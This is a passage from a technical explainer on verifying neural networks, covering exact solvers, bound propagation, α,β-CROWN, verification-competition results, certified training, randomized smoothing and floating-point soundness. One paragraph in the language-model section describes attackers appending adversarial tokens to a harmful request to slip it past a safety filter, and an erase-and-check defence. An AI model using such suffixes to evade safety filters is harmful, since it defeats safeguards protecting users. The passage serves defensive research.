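Although many patterns are impossible for a given set of inputs, a fast method that works for every ReLU network is very unlikely to exist. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one in decades.

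The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when $a=b=0$ and $c=1$, which is also the only case in which

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$$

equals 1 instead of 0. One neuron per clause is therefore enough, and the output $y_1 = 1-\sum(\text{clause neurons})$ reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

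The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the translation has to exclude. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is zero at both ends and positive in between. Its sum over all variables is a second output $y_2$, and requiring $y_2\le 0$ forces every variable to be 0 or 1. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input gives $y_1\ge 1$ and $y_2\le 0$. With $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, the network needs only $c+2v$ neurons in one hidden layer.

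The annual verification competition uses networks of this size and form as a benchmark. It includes 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, with up to 100 variables. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools solved all 100 formulas. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so an engineer can't use it to predict how long a particular network will take to verify.

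### Exact methods

A verification tool is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts. Incomplete tools are typically still sound, so they may fail to give an answer but should not report a false property as proved (König, 2025, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*).

The first practical complete method came from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a family of techniques that combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output. It first ignores the connection between them and uses the simplex algorithm for linear programs to find values that satisfy the linear constraints. Some pairs will then be inconsistent, such as an input of −2 with an output of 1. The algorithm repairs one pair at a time by changing one of its variables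 and adjusting the rest. If the same pair keeps becoming inconsistent, the algorithm splits the problem into a case where that neuron is on and a case where it is off. Often it needs to split only a small share of the neurons. Its successor, Marabou, also delays splitting and, as König describes, deduces facts about the activation functions that simplify them.

The other exact approach hands the whole query to a commercial optimiser as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input $t$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. With a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, four inequalities express $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ exactly:

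$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge t,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le t-l(1-a)$$

Setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$, and setting $a=1$ forces $y=t$. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2019) showed that the difficulty of solving the problem depends heavily on how tight the bounds $l$ and $u$ are. If they show that $t$ is always positive or always negative, the neuron needs no whole-number variable. Tight bounds also make the remaining whole-number variables easier to determine.

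The ACAS Xu queries show the progress since 2017. Katz and colleagues' first runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition tests four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries, and allows 116 seconds per query. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. A few of those 47 queries were never requirements, because Katz and colleagues had exempted three networks from the head-on property, which the competition tests on all 45.

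### A bound worked by hand

Most of the progress came from computing a range that is guaranteed to contain all the outputs, which takes less computation than finding their exact range. If the whole computed range satisfies the condition, the property holds.

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

For negative $x$ both terms are zero, and for positive $x$ the output is $2x-x=x$, so the true range is 0 to 1.

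The simplest form of bound propagation passes intervals through the network. Since $2x$ lies between −2 and 2, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and the second lies between 0 and 1. The smallest value of the first minus the largest of the second is −1, and the largest of the first minus the smallest of the second is 2, so $z$ lies between −1 and 2. This range contains every possible value of $z$ but is three times too wide, because the lower limit combines a first ReLU at $x\le 0$ with a second ReLU at $x=1$. Intervals lose the information that both neurons depend on the same $x$, and in a deep network such errors multiply from layer to layer.

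Linear relaxation keeps that information by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. For an input $t$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$,

$$\alpha t\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(t)\ \le\ \frac{u(t-l)}{u-l}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the example, the first ReLU lies between $2\alpha_1x$ and $x+1$, and the second lies between $\alpha_2x$ and $(x+1)/2$.

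For a lower limit on $z$, we combine the lower line of the first neuron with the upper line of the second, because the second has a minus sign:

$$z\ \ge\ 2\alpha_1x-\frac{x+1}{2}=\Big(2\alpha_1-\tfrac12\Big)x-\tfrac12$$

The smallest value of this line for $x$ from −1 to 1 is $-\tfrac12-|2\alpha_1-\tfrac12|$. A slope of $\alpha_1=0$ gives −1, which is no better than intervals, and $\alpha_1=1$ gives −2, which is worse. The best slope, $\alpha_1=\tfrac14$, gives −0.5. Similarly, $z\le 1+(1-\alpha_2)x$, and $\alpha_2=1$ gives an upper limit of 1. With the best slopes, the range is therefore −0.5 to 1.

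A real network has thousands of these slopes. In alpha-optimisation, a verifier improves them step by step with the same gradient methods used to train networks. It can safely stop at any step, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

The bound proves $z>-0.6$ but neither proves nor disproves $z>-0.1$, so the verifier splits the input range at $x=0$. For $x$ from −1 to 0, both neurons are off and $z=0$. For $x$ from 0 to 1, both are on, the lines coincide with the ReLU, and $z=x$. Together the two halves give the exact range of 0 to 1. Splitting would not have tightened the interval bounds on the right half, which would still be −1 to 2.

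Branch and bound computes a bound, splits the problem where the bound is inconclusive, and bounds each part again. Splitting cannot prove a false property, so verifiers usually begin with a quick search for a counterexample.

### How α,β-CROWN combines these steps

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team centred on the University of Illinois. Its developers describe it in a tutorial for control engineers, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026). It rewrites each query as $F(x)>0$ for all $x$ in a box with limits $\ell_i\le x_i\le u_i$, and then computes a linear function that never exceeds $F$ there:

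$$F(x)\ \ge\ \sum_i a_ix_i+b$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $x_i=\ell_i$ wherever $a_i$ is positive and $x_i=u_i$ wherever it is negative. If this minimum is above zero, the property is proved for that box. Otherwise the program splits the box, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the smaller boxes at once. To prove stability, $F$ can include a model of the plant and a Lyapunov function as well as the network.

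With thousands of input pixels, cutting the input box in half thousands of times is impractical, so the program can instead split on a neuron, with one case for on and one for off. Each case adds a condition on the neuron's input, and the letter β refers to how the program uses that condition. In the example, suppose the first neuron is on, so that $2x\ge 0$. The lower limit becomes $2x-(x+1)/2=1.5x-0.5$, but its minimum over the original box is −2, at $x=-1$, which this case excludes. Solving a linear program would take the condition into account, but subtracting $\beta x$ with some $\beta\ge0$ is faster. Where $x\ge0$, this can only lower the line, so the bound remains valid, and with $\beta=1.5$ the minimum over the whole box rises from −2 to −0.5. The remaining error comes from the second neuron and disappears when the program recomputes that neuron's input range as 0 to 1.

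Splitting on neurons makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because there are finitely many activation patterns and fixing any one of them leaves a linear problem. In the worst case, the method must still check $2^n$ cases for $n$ neurons.

### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared such tools every year since 2020. Each instance is a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, usually with a total time limit of six hours. In 2025 the organisers ran every tool on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earned nothing for no answer, and lost 150 for a wrong one. If tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. The best tool on each benchmark received a benchmark score of 100, and the others received proportional scores.

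Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, which left seven in the ranking. The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the highest possible scores were 1,600 and 2,400.

| Tool | Score 2025 | Decided 2025 | Score 2026 | Decided 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
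| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |

NeuralSAT combines bounds with the clause learning of modern SAT solvers. PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum mostly propagate geometric shapes (zonotopes and star sets) that, like linear bounds, preserve the dependence between neurons. Some results listed as "proved" in the table are not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and optimises from the most extreme ones, and its developer calls its positive verdicts unsound. For larger networks, NNV relies partly on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The 2025 organisers also published a second ranking with a small allowance for rounding, in which α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600 and nnenum overtook NNV.

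In 2025, the winner decided 95 percent of the 2,699 benchmark instances, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. That percentage makes the field look stronger than it is, because 1,080 of the instances, or 40 percent, concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 94 percent of 3,373 instances.

Thirteen tools competed in 2026, and a new tool, Vibecheck, scored within 3 percent of the winner. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Their older tool, nnenum, finished eleventh.

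Another new entry, SuperSimple, is a useful baseline because it searches for counterexamples and computes optimised linear bounds but never splits. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. These results somewhat exaggerate the value of splitting, because some benchmarks omit instances that simple bounds can prove and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, counterexamples seem much easier to find than proofs.

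An engineer choosing among these tools should look at more than the winner, because developers tune their tools for the benchmarks. König instead ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, and each of the best ones solved queries that others could not.

### What the size of a network means

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 2025 winner decided all 18 queries about it, but this does not show that verifiers can handle networks of that size in general. The queries range from changing one of the 150,528 colour values to changing all of them. When only one value changes, the set of inputs is a line segment, and most neurons stay either on or off along it.

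| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

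These are α,β-CROWN's 2025 results, from Kaulen and colleagues. More than a third of the queries on the vision transformers remained open, although these networks are almost 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 and each colour value could change by only 1/255. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, multiply uncertain quantities by each other in their attention layers, and straight lines enclose such products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. To make verification feasible, the proposers reduced the networks to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The resulting classifiers get only about 60 percent of ordinary images right.

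The undecided shares are not failure rates for typical images, because the benchmarks select for harder queries. For the transformers, the proposers removed images whose classification an attack could change and images that basic bounds could easily verify. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also leave out the easy proofs. On the CIFAR-100 networks, the winning tool decided 129 of 200 queries in 2025 and 160 in 2026.

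Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. Difficulty depends more on how many inputs vary and by how much, how many neurons can switch within that set, and which operations the network contains. It also depends on the weights, even between networks that compute the same function. The hand-worked network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ computes the same function as a single $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, for which plain intervals give the true range of 0 to 1. The tool Relusplitter uses this effect to rewrite a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. In 2025 the winner decided only 78 percent of the queries produced this way.

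### Certified training

If equivalent networks can be easy or hard to verify, it makes sense to train networks to be easy to verify. A more basic reason to change the training is that many ordinary classifiers are not robust, and a better verifier only finds their counterexamples faster.

Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst nearby input that an attack can find, instead of on the example itself, but a stronger attack may find a worse one. Certified training reduces an upper limit on the error over the whole box around the example. In the simplest version, the program passes the box through the network as intervals and assembles the most pessimistic scores, with the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all the others:

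$$\hat f_c=\min\text{-bound of } f_c,\qquad \hat f_j=\max\text{-bound of } f_j\ \ (j\neq c)$$

The training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error of $\hat f$, which favours weights that give tight intervals. If the correct class has the highest score in $\hat f$, the network is robust on that example. The training also restricts the network, which reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. Recent methods reduce this loss by minimising a weighted mixture of the adversarial and interval errors, then using a stronger verifier such as α,β-CROWN for the final proof.

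Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for six convolutional networks trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change up to $\varepsilon$ alters the result. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and $\varepsilon$ | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
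|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and good networks without any guarantee exceed 95 percent accuracy on it. A network with proofs for two thirds of the images, against changes of two brightness steps, loses more than ten points of ordinary accuracy. At eight steps, which a person would still barely notice, nearly two thirds of the images have no guarantee.

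The timeouts also make some of the networks hard to compare. At 2/255 the wide network seems less robust than the standard one, but if all its undecided images were robust, its certified accuracy would be almost 75 percent. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out.

These numbers concern changes of a few brightness steps, chosen independently for each colour value. This is a reasonable model of sensor noise or of a deliberate attack on the image file. It doesn't cover rain, a shadow across the road, or a slightly different camera angle, which change many values by far more. Some competition benchmarks address such changes by placing a second network in front of the classifier. The second network turns a few numbers, such as a degree of shear, into an altered image, and the verifier varies only those few numbers. The proof covers only the distortions that the second network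 generates, and validation has to check whether these resemble real ones.

### Randomized smoothing

Unlike the methods described so far, randomized smoothing can certify a large, modern image classifier against changes to the whole image, because it uses only the network's outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to build a new classifier $g$ from any existing one. To classify an image, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of it, runs the original network on each, and returns the most frequent class.

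Suppose that class appears with probability $p>\tfrac12$. Then $g$ returns the same class for every image within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, for example, $R$ is about 0.64.

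Moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, which limits how much the probability can change. Among all classifiers with probability $p$ at the original image, the one whose probability falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r<R$. Since no classifier does worse, the result holds for classifiers of any size.

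Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a real network, so the certificate relies on sampling, typically with 100,000 noisy copies at 99.9 percent confidence. Even if the network assigns every copy to the same class, the sample supports only $p\ge 0.99993$, by the same reasoning as for a test without failures. This limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

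Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71 percent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023). They used an existing image-generating network to remove the noise before passing the image to an existing classifier, and trained neither further.

These figures look much better than those for certified training, but they measure something different. A radius of 0.5 allows a large change to a few colour values. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, each value can move by only about a third of one brightness step. On CIFAR-10, the corners of the box with $\varepsilon=2/255$ are already at a distance of 0.43 from its centre.

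The certificate applies to $g$, so a control system that relies on it has to run the network many times for each decision. If a camera takes 30 images a second, using only 100 noisy copies of each requires 3,000 evaluations a second, and a vote over so few copies is less reliable than the certificate assumes.

### Language models

The competition's sentence classifiers come closest to a language application with a safety requirement. One dataset contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, which a chatbot should recognise and answer truthfully, and another contains medical queries. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies a 30-dimensional version of that vector. For each sentence, the proposers generated variants with the same meaning, from misspellings to full paraphrases, and computed the smallest box containing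 all the resulting vectors. The task is to determine whether the network classifies every point in that box correctly.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 such queries in 2025 and found 647 of them false, although the proposers had trained the networks to be robust on these boxes. Some of the violations may not correspond to any sentence, because a box also contains points that no sentence produces. The 433 proofs have the opposite weakness. They say nothing about the language model that produces the vectors, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

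None of the competition's benchmarks requires a proof about text that a language model generates, and larger computers alone wouldn't make such proofs feasible. A small change to an image can be defined clearly, for example as one that keeps every colour value within 1/255 of the original. Words have no such scale, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The output condition is even harder to define, because no inequality on the network's outputs expresses that an answer is truthful or harmless. Each generated word also becomes part of the next input, so any looseness in the bounds accumulates over the length of the answer.

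A proof about a filter around the model can give a narrower guarantee. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who appends up to $d$ tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request to hide it from a safety filter. Their method erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $d$, and runs the filter on every version. The system rejects the request if the filter flags any version. One version is the original harmful request, so if the filter recognises that request on its own, no suffix of up to $d$ tokens can hide it. The proof holds for any filter and any language model, but each additional version is another chance to reject a harmless request. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of extending it.

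## Whether a proof holds for the software that runs

Most verifiers prove statements about a function on real numbers, but the aircraft or car runs a program that stores each number in limited bits and rounds after nearly every operation. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, lists the layers and weights. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that it omits many implementation details. The order of the additions, the precision of intermediate results and the code for functions such as tanh depend on the software library and the processor. Two programs can therefore implement the same file correctly and still give slightly different outputs.

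### Rounding and the order of addition

Networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, and around 100 million it is 8. Adding the same three numbers in two different orders then gives two different results:

$$(10^8-10^8)+1=1,\qquad 10^8+(-10^8+1)=0$$

In the second sum, the computer can't store −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000, so the 1 disappears. If a specification required the sum to be positive, whether the program met it would depend on the order of the additions.

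The numbers inside a network rarely differ this much in size, so discrepancies usually appear only in the last few digits. But a single neuron may add thousands of products. A graphics processor splits such a sum into parts, and another model of processor may split it differently. A new compiler version can also reorder the additions, or combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

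Rounding can also break a property that holds exactly on paper. The activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ increases, but Manino and colleagues show that its 32-bit version sometimes does. At $x=15$ the program returns 0.9375, and at about 15.0000029 it returns about 0.93749994. Adding 1 takes the second input past 16, where neighbouring numbers are twice as far apart, so the computer rounds the denominator up and the result is too small. The difference is too small for a pilot to notice, but interval bounds for an increasing function usually rely on its values at the two ends of the range, so the program's output can fall just outside them.

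### Quantised weights and surrounding code

Quantisation changes a network much more than rounding does. To save memory and time, engineers replace the 32-bit weights with small integers, often 8-bit, multiplied by a common scale. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the steps are about 0.008 wide and each weight can change by up to 0.004. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1, the errors could total about 12 in the worst case. They mostly cancel in practice, but that can't be assumed in a proof. The quantised network is a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't apply to it.

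Even without rounding errors, mistakes in the code before and after the network can invalidate a proof. The ACAS Xu property for an intruder straight ahead covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet. If the software supplied metres by mistake, the proof would instead cover intruders about 4,900 to 5,900 feet away. Image software often divides colour values by their standard deviation. If that is 0.25, a proof for changes of up to 1/255 in the scaled values covers changes of only a quarter of a brightness step in the original image. After the network runs, ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest score, but most classifier code picks the highest, so software that reused a standard routine would issue the worst-rated advisory. Running a few test cases with known answers through the complete software should catch most of these mistakes.

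### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that a network could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, so the counterexample could violate the property on the tool's machine but not on the organisers'. They had not seen this problem in earlier years. To account for it, they scored the tools twice, first with no tolerance and then with a tolerance of one in a million when checking for a violation.

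The table counts wrong results, including reported violations without a valid counterexample. The percentages are shares of all the verdicts each tool gave.

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of one in a million | Share with tolerance | Where the extra errors arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 29% | Sentence classifiers |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1.1% | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 1.7% | CIFAR-100 classifiers |
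| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 0.7% | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0.1% | Images from a moving camera |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |

SobolBox has by far the most errors, but it is a sampling tool and isn't presented as giving sound proofs. NNV relies partly on conformal prediction, which may explain its errors. It reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved only 100.

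Every error that the tolerance added was a claimed proof contradicted by another tool's counterexample, a conflict the first scoring had missed. On the 50 queries of SoundnessBench, a benchmark for testing verifiers, α,β-CROWN received full points for 50 counterexamples, while CORA received points for 18 proofs and NeuralSAT for 12. These results can't all be right, but since a tolerance of a millionth changed the outcome, the counterexamples probably lie very close to the boundary, and some of the 30 contradicted proofs may be due to rounding rather than faulty reasoning.

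Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the specified set, and the organisers run the network on a CPU with one fixed version of a software library. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 1/10,000, the tool keeps its points but its counterexample can't discredit another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that these rules make borderline results reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. An engineer should run any counterexample on the product's own software and hardware, which are a more natural reference than the organisers' setup.

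### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers are also large programs with ordinary bugs. Comparing tools with each other exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou marked every query about a set of vision transformers as proved. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

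Something similar may have happened in 2026. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the top score. Its proofs may be correct, but the benchmark was unlikely to expose false ones, because its proposers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. On two other benchmarks, ACT gave ten wrong results.

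SoundnessBench addresses this problem with networks that have known counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs that the usual attacks fail to find. Verifiers normally try these attacks first, so an easily found counterexample would never test the proof procedure. The benchmark contains 206 planted counterexamples, along with ordinary queries so that developers can't assume every property is false. If a tool reports a proof of a property that has a planted counterexample, the tool is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

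The competition's 2025 version of the benchmark contained only false properties, so a tool could have scored perfectly without being able to prove anything. In 2026, several tools each proved 14 of the 60 queries. Eight of NeuralSAT's 35 verdicts were wrong, as was one of the 60 from α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark.

SAT ReLU, the benchmark of logic formulas translated into networks, can expose both false proofs and false counterexamples because its author knows in advance which formulas have a solution. In 2025, 33 of SobolBox's 43 verdicts were wrong, and the other six tools made no errors. In 2026, SuperSimple got 14 of 79 wrong and CORA 1 of 100. These networks have only one hidden layer and no convolutions or attention, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the rest of a verifier's code is correct.

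In the 2026 main track, NeuralSAT had 94 wrong or unsupported results (3.4 percent of its verdicts), nnenum had 58 (4.0 percent), and α,β-CROWN had one in more than 3,000. PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. The new tool Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes its counterexamples. These totals combine invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, with false proofs, which can put an unsafe network into service.

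An engineer can reduce the risk by running two verifiers, provided they don't share the faulty code. SuperSimple, for example, computes its bounds with the α,β-CROWN team's software library, so its agreement with α,β-CROWN is weaker evidence than agreement between verifiers that share no code.

### Published failures from rounding

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) searched for cases where a complete verifier's proof fails because of rounding, and found them. It concludes that a verifier gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks unless it models floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively.

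Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the network's exact real-number output, even though the verifier itself computes with rounded numbers. A practically sound verifier bounds the output of the deployed program, which may vary between runs. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

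These failures came from deliberate attacks, so we can't use them to estimate an error rate for networks that engineers train in good faith. I would worry about them mainly when the network comes from an untrusted supplier or when a property holds only by a tiny margin.

### Remedies and their cost

A verifier that uses outward-rounded arithmetic rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. To three decimals, it would store one third as the range from 0.333 to 0.334. The ranges always contain the exact result, but they become slightly wider with each operation, and the verifier has to control the direction of rounding throughout. This is difficult with the fast matrix routines of graphics processors, which normally round to the nearest number. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when the tool runs without a graphics processor, although the leading verifiers get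 much of their speed from using one.

Outward rounding controls errors in the verifier, but the deployed program makes its own. A standard result limits these too. If a neuron adds $n$ products $w_kx_k$, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

$$\frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_k|w_kx_k|$$

whatever the order of addition, as long as $nu<1$ and no number becomes too large or too small for the format. Here $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers. With 3,072 products, the limit is about 0.02 percent of the sum of their absolute values. A verifier could add this allowance at every neuron and carry it through the later layers, but it would then fail to prove some true properties that hold by a small margin. For BFloat16, a 16-bit format, $u$ is 1/256, so the formula gives no limit for sums of 256 or more products unless the hardware keeps the running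 total in a longer format. More generally, Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness requires significantly more computation than theoretical soundness.

Quantisation can also help if engineers verify the quantised network itself. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the available bits. Verification is still difficult because the network has to round its results back to a few bits between layers, which turns smooth functions into step functions with many steps. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions methods that translate such networks into propositional logic, with true-or-false variables instead of real numbers.

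The competition includes an extreme case of quantisation, traffic-sign classifiers whose quantised weights can only be +1 or −1. In 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the 45 queries, and no tool proved either of the other two. Since at most two of the properties could be true, the results are better evidence of how fragile those classifiers are than of how much computation proofs require.

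Engineers could instead verify the C program directly, with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 small programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The researchers already knew the right answers, in some cases because they had tried every possible input, which is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number. On average the tools gave correct verdicts for 11 percent of the programs and incorrect ones for 3 percent, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them the code for functions such as tanh barely helped.

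Proof certificates guard against bugs in the verifier. The verifier records its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check, so engineers need to trust only the checker. For the hand-worked network $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a certificate for $z>-0.1$ would contain the split at $x=0$ and the lower limits $z\ge0$ on the left and $z\ge x$ on the right. The checker confirms that the two halves cover the whole input range, that each limit holds on its half, and that both limits stay above −0.1.

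A difficult query can produce many thousands of such cases, and the verifier has to record them all for the checker. Zhou and colleagues also note that existing certificate methods each work only with a particular verifier. The organisers of both competitions list mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal. Even a correct certificate usually covers the network as a function on real numbers, so engineers still need a limit on the deployed program's rounding errors. If they quantise the network afterwards, they need a new certificate.

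## Gain and phase margins, and why they do not carry over to a network

The stability of an aircraft controlled by a neural network depends on the plant as well as the network, so a proof about the network's outputs is not enough to establish it. The model of the plant is always somewhat wrong, and engineers allow for that error in linear loops with stability margins.

### Margins of a linear loop

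If a sine wave enters a stable linear system, a sine wave of the same frequency eventually comes out, with a different amplitude and a delay. The ratio of output amplitude to input amplitude is the gain at that frequency, and the delay, measured in degrees of a cycle, is the phase. The frequency response combines the gain and phase at each frequency $\omega$ into one complex number. For a plant and controller in series, engineers write it as $L(j\omega)$.

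Suppose a wave at some frequency comes back around the loop at its original size but upside down. The controller subtracts it from the desired signal, which is the same as adding the original wave, so the oscillation sustains itself. This is the boundary of instability, where $L(j\omega)=-1$.

A modelling error multiplies $L$ by some factor $f$. The gain is higher if the real control surfaces are more effective than the model assumes, and the phase lags more if the actuators or computers are slower. The gain margin is the range of positive numbers $f$ for which the loop stays stable, and the phase margin is the largest phase shift for which it stays stable at unchanged gain.

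Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, work through the example

$$L(s)=\frac{25}{s^3+10s^2+10s+10}$$

At 3.16 radians per second, a sine wave sent around the loop returns inverted at 1/3.6 of its original size, so the gain can rise by a factor of up to 3.6 before the loop becomes unstable. Lowering the gain never destabilises this loop. At 1.78 radians per second, the wave returns at full size and 29.1 degrees short of inverted, which is the phase margin.

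A pure delay of $\tau$ seconds does not change the gain but adds a lag of $\omega\tau$ radians at frequency $\omega$. The delay margin is therefore the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which the gain is 1, or the smallest such ratio if there are several such frequencies. Here it is 0.508/1.78, about 0.29 seconds. Faster loops tolerate less delay. With a phase margin of 45 degrees at 10 radians per second, the limit is 79 milliseconds, and the interval between images from a camera that takes 30 a second uses up 33 milliseconds of that.

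A linear system responds in the same proportion to small and large waves, so one calculation covers motions of every size as long as the loop stays linear.

### What the specifications require

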